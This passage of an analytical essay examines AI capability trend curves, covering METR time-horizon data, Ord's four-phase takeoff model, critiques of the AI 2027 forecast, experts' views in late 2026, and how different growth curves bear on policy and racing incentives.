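Mowshowitz reports that, in METR's study of Anthropic, the company's models have gained points on this index about twice as fast since October 2025 as in earlier periods. If time horizons kept their past relation to the index, doubling the slope would halve their doubling time. But the doubling time in METR's November update is 3.6 months, not much shorter than the 4.3 months Moss estimated in February, so progress in 2026 appears to have sped up more on the index than in time horizons. One reason may be that the doubled pace is for a single company.

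The shape of the index's trend also depends on which trend lines one draws. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's points without the trend lines and then with several alternatives. One alternative, a jump when the Mythos models arrived followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the points quite well. Because the jump would not recur, this fit implies slower future progress than a doubled slope does.

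### Progress on messier work

Both measures rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train AI systems on. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

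A high score on an index does not guarantee good results on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR says its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, and its human times are for people new to a project. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026 because OpenAI's internal horizon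 grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. Four months is a short time, but if the difference lasts, METR's exponential will be a poor guide to how quickly AI is improving at the work companies give it.

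## How the categories are used in forecasts and policy

Exponential growth, takeoff and saturation could be successive stages of one trajectory, as in the sequence Ord considers plausible, rather than rival forecasts. People who studied different stages would then disagree about the whole curve, even if each described their own stage correctly.

### One trajectory, four phases

Ord numbers the phases from 0 to 3. In phase 0, people do all the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at human speed. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time (the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes) falls towards the minimum set by machine speed. Growth is superexponential while this lasts. In phase 2, the generation time has reached its minimum, so growth is exponential again but much faster. In phase 3, capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

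Suppose each round of the loop doubles capability until it nears a ceiling of a trillion times the starting level. A round takes six months at first. After three years, AI begins to shorten the rounds, and each takes 10% less time than the last until a round takes one month.

| Phase | Length | Time per round | Capability at the end (start = 1) | What the data would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
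| 0 | 36 months | 6 months | 64 | Exponential growth |
| 1 | 45 months | 5.4 months, falling to 1 | 8.4 million | Takeoff, perhaps a singularity |
| 2 | 12 months | 1 month | 34 billion | Exponential growth |
| 3 | 12 months | 1 month, with shrinking gains | 993 billion | Saturation |

On a logarithmic plot, an observer in phase 0 has three years of data that form a straight line. Extending that line through phase 1 predicts roughly 180-fold growth, but capability grows 131,000-fold.

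In phase 1, a hyperbola with a growth exponent of about 1.15 fits the shrinking doubling times exactly. Forecasts based on it are excellent for the first 45 months of the speed-up, until the rounds stop getting shorter. The hyperbola goes to infinity at 54 months, when actual capability is about four billion.

Phase 2 looks like ordinary exponential growth, six times as fast as in phase 0. An observer who knew about both phases could reasonably describe the change as a jump between two eras of steady growth, which is how Hanson describes the Industrial Revolution. By the end of phase 3, a logistic curve fits the latest year of data well and gives the right ceiling. But if the curve is extended backwards, it reaches the starting level less than three years before phase 3 began, whereas the climb actually took almost eight years.

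Ord expects a smoother transition than this, with the growth rate rising more and more slowly towards the end of phase 1. That could give forecasters some warning that growth was about to stop following a hyperbola. The phases also depend on a high ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, capability would level off during phase 1, after about four more doublings, when each round still took around four months. There would be no machine-speed phase, and growth would look much like an S-curve.

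### One starting point, several dates

The forecast behind *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how much depends on the choice of curve. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and use a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025. They estimate how long the horizon must be before AI qualifies as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate is a month and a half of work, and Lifland's is ten years.

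At 2,000 working hours a year, these milestones equal 250 and 20,000 hours, which are about 10 and 16 doublings away. The table gives the dates that follow from the curve alone. The rows in which doublings get longer or shorter use the 10% change per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assume. The logistic rows are added for comparison.

| Assumption about doublings | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
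| Each takes 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| All take 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each takes 10% more time than the last | February 2031 | early 2039 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 2,000 hours | January 2029 | never |
| Logistic, ceiling of 300 hours | November 2029 | never |
| Logistic, ceiling of 40 hours | never | never |

If doubling times shrink, it hardly matters which forecaster is right about the milestone, because the horizon reaches Lifland's only eight months after Jurkovic's, even though Lifland's is 80 times as long. If doubling times stay constant, the gap is 28 months. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,000 hours delays Jurkovic's milestone by about a month and never reaches Lifland's.

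If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by December 2028. With a constant doubling time, it would reach 250 hours that month.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

Lifland gives exponential and superexponential growth a 45% probability each, while Jurkovic gives exponential growth 50% and superexponential growth 40%. Both leave 10% for doublings that get slower, and neither includes a ceiling on the time horizon. These probabilities describe growth before AI starts to automate research. The model adds the effect of that automation separately, so even its "exponential" option eventually speeds up.

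They give two reasons for taking superexponential growth seriously. First, METR's data showed faster doublings from 2024, though from only a few models. Second, they think that for people, the increase in difficulty from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than from one-day to two-day tasks. They admit this may not carry over to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

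Their second method uses RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Because the score has a practical maximum, they fit a logistic curve to the best results, and they conclude that AI will reach a very high score in 2026. They then estimate how long it will take to get from there to a superhuman coder. Although they use a possible hyperbola for time horizons and a logistic for this test score, they interpret levelling off on RE-Bench as a step towards takeoff, since it means that AI has mastered the tasks.

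In the original version, both forecasters' median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 when they extrapolated the time horizon. Lifland moved his to 2029 a month later, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052. When they also allowed for factors outside the models, their April medians were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. They later found a coding error that overstated AI's early contribution to research and had shifted the median by about nine months.

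The blogger titotal criticised the model in detail. One complaint was that readers could not easily tell that the "exponential" option was not exponential throughout. Another was that the forecasters had used their judgement to adjust the RE-Bench dates on top of the logistic fit. The forecasters agreed that they should have explained both more clearly. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* adds that some of titotal's points helped in building a successor model.

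The most serious weakness is how little the superexponential option depends on what AI could do when the forecast began.

If the best system in March 2025 had managed only 15 seconds of work instead of 15 minutes, the 250-hour milestone would come more than two years later with constant doubling times, but only seven months later with shrinking ones. With shrinking times, the forecast barely changes when its starting point is 60 times lower, so it depends mostly on the assumed 10% reduction per doubling. Lifland and Jurkovic have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

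Results since then have not clearly favoured the superexponential option. For August 2025, the curves with constant and shrinking doubling times both give an 80% horizon of a little over half an hour, and METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 25 minutes. For February 2026, they give 82 and 95 minutes respectively, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour. By November 2026, the curves are further apart, at about 5 and 12 hours. The leading models' 50% horizon was then about a working week. If the ratio of their 50% to 80% horizons was between GPT-5's and Opus 4.6's, their 80% horizon was roughly three and a half to seven hours. This range is closer to the constant curve's figure, but the conversion is too rough to exclude an acceleration milder than 10% per doubling.

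The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), lets users set how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. Its default is still superexponential, which AI Futures Project defends by arguing, as Kwa and colleagues also did, that horizons must eventually become infinite. A physicist commenting on the model objected that such curves are unphysical and that an exponential is usually safer.

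An infinite horizon can be physically possible, as Ord's point about perfect reliability shows. But the argument for the default doesn't support any particular rate of acceleration. It would still hold if horizons doubled at a constant pace for another twenty years and rose sharply only at the very end.

The definition of AGI can affect a forecast even more than the choice of growth curve. The write-up of the successor cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

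### Positions in late 2026

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that automated research would then fit so much progress into a single year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

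Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel accepts that AI is much better at settling well-defined questions than at finding new theories, a limit that Ord has stressed. But AI companies mostly want to know which training methods work, and don't need a theory of why. Persistently searching and connecting known ideas could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. For example, a researcher friend of Patel's believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

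This is a good argument that AI will contribute a lot to AI research, but a weaker one that progress will keep accelerating, because the supply of overlooked discoveries may run down and training experiments need far more computing power than checking a proof does.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a reader who uses AI at work every day and reports seeing nothing like the forecast pace. Patel agrees that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all office work, because present models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. The forecast therefore depends on a takeoff in AI research that would remove such limits, and ordinary users would not necessarily see signs of it beforehand.

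Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for such a takeoff insufficient. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about an explosion driven by software alone, which Erdil takes to mean perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

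These differences are smaller than the labels make them seem. Both give substantial probability to a takeoff and to no takeoff, and Patel reports that they agreed the situation already calls for a serious plan. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, helps explain why by separating the direction of a forecast from its speed and scale. Someone can agree that AI will do more and more AI research, and that the effects will be large, without expecting either to happen within a few years.

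*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) divides views differently, on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects. "Technological determinists" take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among those who take both seriously.

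Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but their effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, so they in effect draw one curve for AI and a slower one for society. They use medicine as an example. If finding a drug takes three years and testing it takes seven, AI that found drugs instantly would shorten the process from ten years to seven, and further improvements in AI would not shorten it any more until testing became faster. They therefore think the next step is to ask how to speed up testing, for instance by simulating some tests on computers.

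Narayanan and Kapoor's chart leaves open which curve AI capability will follow. Their emphasis has changed since 2025, when *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presented their view as an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. They now want to test directly whether AI can automate AI research. In a first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents.

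That result and Patel's view involve different ways of judging research, so they conflict less than they seem to. Reviewers ask whether a paper is new, sound and important, while a company can simply check whether a change improves its next model. The disagreement is largely about how much AI research can be judged by that simpler check.

### Policies for different curves

People who expect a takeoff tend to want governments to act before it begins. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

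Suppose a government decides to act once doubling times have halved, which would be fairly strong evidence of acceleration. In the four-phase example, that happens about 28 months into phase 1. The rounds reach their minimum length 17 months later, and capability grows another thousandfold in that time.

Ord lists several possible restrictions, including limits on how much capability may increase per month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. In the example, a limit of 12% a month would allow all the growth in phase 0 and stop the acceleration in phase 1. If progress stayed exponential at the phase 0 pace, or levelled off, the limit would barely restrict it. A pause at a fixed level, by contrast, applies however slowly AI gets there. For people who doubt that a takeoff is coming, the monthly limit is therefore a precaution with little downside, but it would work only if regulators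 could agree on a measure of capability, which may be difficult.

People who expect effects to lag behind capability give priority to preparing society. Kapoor and colleagues favour many kinds of defence and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected. Such preparation would be useful on any of the curves, though a fast takeoff might leave too little time for it.

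Some commentators doubt that policy should depend on this classification. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that no explosion was imminent. Smith published that essay and later went further on the same blog, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). Smith observes that nearly every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it, and has come to doubt that this is the right discussion. This doubt has some merit because steady growth can also produce dangerous systems, but the growth curve still determines how long people have to respond to them.

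### The burden of proof and the race

Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists, who expect AI to transform society, carry the heavier burden of proof because they have to defend an answer to each of the three questions that divide the camps, while a skeptic needs to reject only one of those answers. The strong version of transformationalism also requires certainty about all three, which Fisher and Severini say is closer to faith in technology than to science. They do not consider the weaker version impossible to defend.

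Fisher and Severini stress this burden because they think the belief that AGI is inevitable can help to fulfil itself. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superintelligent machines would drive people to try to build them before others did. Fisher and Severini call this a "competition explosion" and would add it to Chalmers's intelligence and speed explosions. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Doubt would leave governments and companies more room to decide how the technology develops. They also want historians, philosophers and political theorists to have a say in the forecasts, because the disputed assumptions are not purely technical.

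The expected curve affects the incentive to race. If one company in the four-phase example is three months behind another, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's in phase 0 and eight times as capable in phase 2. A year into phase 3, the gap has shrunk to about 5%. A short delay therefore matters much more to a company that expects a takeoff than to one that expects saturation soon. Ord likewise warns that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

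But belief in a takeoff also leads some people to oppose a race. Hinton and Bengio cite the possibility of a takeoff as a reason for governments to step in, and Patel concludes from the debate with Erdil and Kokotajlo that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Kapoor and colleagues complain that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its determinism. The belief seems to speed AI up or slow it down depending on whether those who hold it trust their rivals to stop as well.

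The argument about the burden of proof has a similar limit. It counts against the claim that a transformation is certain, but it does not show that saturation or steady growth is more likely, because these are forecasts too. If each of the three transformationalist assumptions independently had an 80% chance of being true, all three would hold about 51% of the time. A forecast that AI will level off by 2030 also depends on three assumptions, namely that growth has a ceiling, that the ceiling is near, and that no new method will raise it. At 80% each, the chance that all three hold is again about 51%. Steady growth for decades requires new methods or more research effort to keep arriving at the right pace.

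A skeptic can avoid having to defend a forecast by not making one, but a government can't. A decision to build power stations, fund safety research or do nothing for five years depends on some expectation about AI, even if nobody writes it down. Fisher and Severini accept part of this argument when they hold Modis's S-curves to the same standard as Kurzweil's exponentials. By that standard, the more specific claim needs more evidence, whether it predicts exponential growth or saturation.
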